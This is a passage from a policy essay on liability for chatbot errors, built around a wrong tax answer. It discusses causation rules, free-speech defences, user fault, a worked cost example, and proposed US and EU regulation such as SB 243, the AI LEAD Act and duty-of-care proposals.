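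The law has partial answers. Under the EU Directive, if a claimant proves a defect and has suffered the kind of damage it typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage, but the company can rebut this presumption, perhaps with figures like these. Some American states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning, which favors claimants because people often ignore warnings. Courts could also award each victim 13% of her loss, just as some already award partial damages when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of recovery. Regulators avoid much of the problem because they can act on the total harm.

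Causation is more complicated when an AI agent acts by itself. If the woman had told an agent to "sort out my taxes" and it had filed the return, she might never have seen the wrong answer. Mukherjee and Chang argue that this autonomy hides the human choices behind a harm. They propose that courts examine the system's features, including its safeguards, as evidence of how carefully people built and used it.

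### Free speech, personal responsibility and cost

Companies can also argue that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers as speech. In the Florida State University litigation, a victim's widow has replied that the amendment can't shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The judge in *Garcia* wasn't prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, which left the question open.

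The free-speech argument is strong against a rule that punishes wrong answers, because people need to be able to discuss tax or medicine without being certain. It is weaker against a requirement to test how often users accept serious errors, and weaker still against a ban on false advertising. A rule that forced chatbots to attach a government-written warning to every answer could raise a separate constitutional problem.

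Users are partly responsible too. The woman could have phoned the tax office, and with €10,000 at stake, checking was clearly worthwhile. Both systems let a court reduce a claimant's damages for her own fault, so it can take her carelessness into account as well as the company's.

US courts may cancel a tax penalty for someone who reasonably relied on a qualified adviser, but they have generally refused to do so for people who blamed their tax software. If people increasingly use chatbots as tax advisers, they will bear a risk of penalties that they could reduce by paying an accountant, though many can't afford one.

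This is also why too much liability could do harm. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 tax questions. It gets 970 right, each worth $20 to the user. Users act on 20 of the wrong answers and lose $300 each time. In total, users gain $19,400 and lose $6,000, so they are $13,400 better off. If the company earns one cent per question, it makes $10. If it had to pay the full $6,000, it would stop answering tax questions or charge much more for them.

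A rule limited to defects avoids much of this problem. If sources and hedges cost the company $2 and prevent half the loss, it should be liable for leaving them out. Once it adds them, it isn't liable for the errors that remain unless another reasonable improvement would have prevented them. The company still makes $8, and users lose $3,000 less. The example assumes that courts can recognise a reasonable design, and a company that doubts this may refuse to answer difficult questions to be safe.

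### Narrow safeguards or a duty of care?

Legislators could write clearer rules than courts can develop case by case. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person could think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also send a reminder at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. But the law doesn't address accuracy, so it wouldn't help someone who received wrong tax advice.

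The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue over defective design or inadequate warnings. As introduced, it also counts financial injury as harm, so it could remove the obstacle to the tax claim. Congress has not passed it.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, prefers narrower safeguards. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills and warns that conflicting rules would make compliance harder without doing much to protect children. She recommends parental controls, more research, industry standards and measures aimed at documented harms, and advises against relying on warning labels or scapegoating sycophancy.

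Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a duty of care instead. Companies would have to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The advocacy group says that companies can quietly drop voluntary promises and that lawsuits may come too late. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, and the group expects its technology to remain in use under licence to other companies.

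Both proposals are about children, but the same arguments apply to adults. Ambrose is right to be sceptical of warning labels. Her advice on sycophancy is less convincing, because developers can measure sycophancy and reduce it with further training. She also calls for clear standards for licensed AI professional services. These could cover a product sold as a tax adviser, but might not cover a general chatbot that answers the same question without being sold as one.

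A duty of care would cover both products, but a company might not know in advance what it had to do. Legislators could reduce the uncertainty by limiting the duty to serious errors in a few areas, such as medicine, law and tax, and by accepting a good result on an approved test as evidence of reasonable care.

A recent EU rule could serve as a model. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose, as well as those where such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. Providers must consider foreseeable misuse and correct problems that people report. A similar rule for health or tax chatbots could apply where users predictably act on serious errors and the provider hasn't taken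 reasonable measures to prevent this. It would be harder to enforce, because a regulator can recognise a banned image by looking at it but would have to study users to find overreliance.

Someone other than the company would also have to check the results. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) points out that the AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, both depend mainly on companies assessing themselves. The company chooses the method and defines which behaviour counts as harmful. EU food law, by contrast, defines what is safe, and national authorities take samples. Chatbot conversations are harder to sample because only the user and the company can see them. Regulators would need either users who agree to share their conversations or a legal right to examine the company's records, with strict privacy protection.
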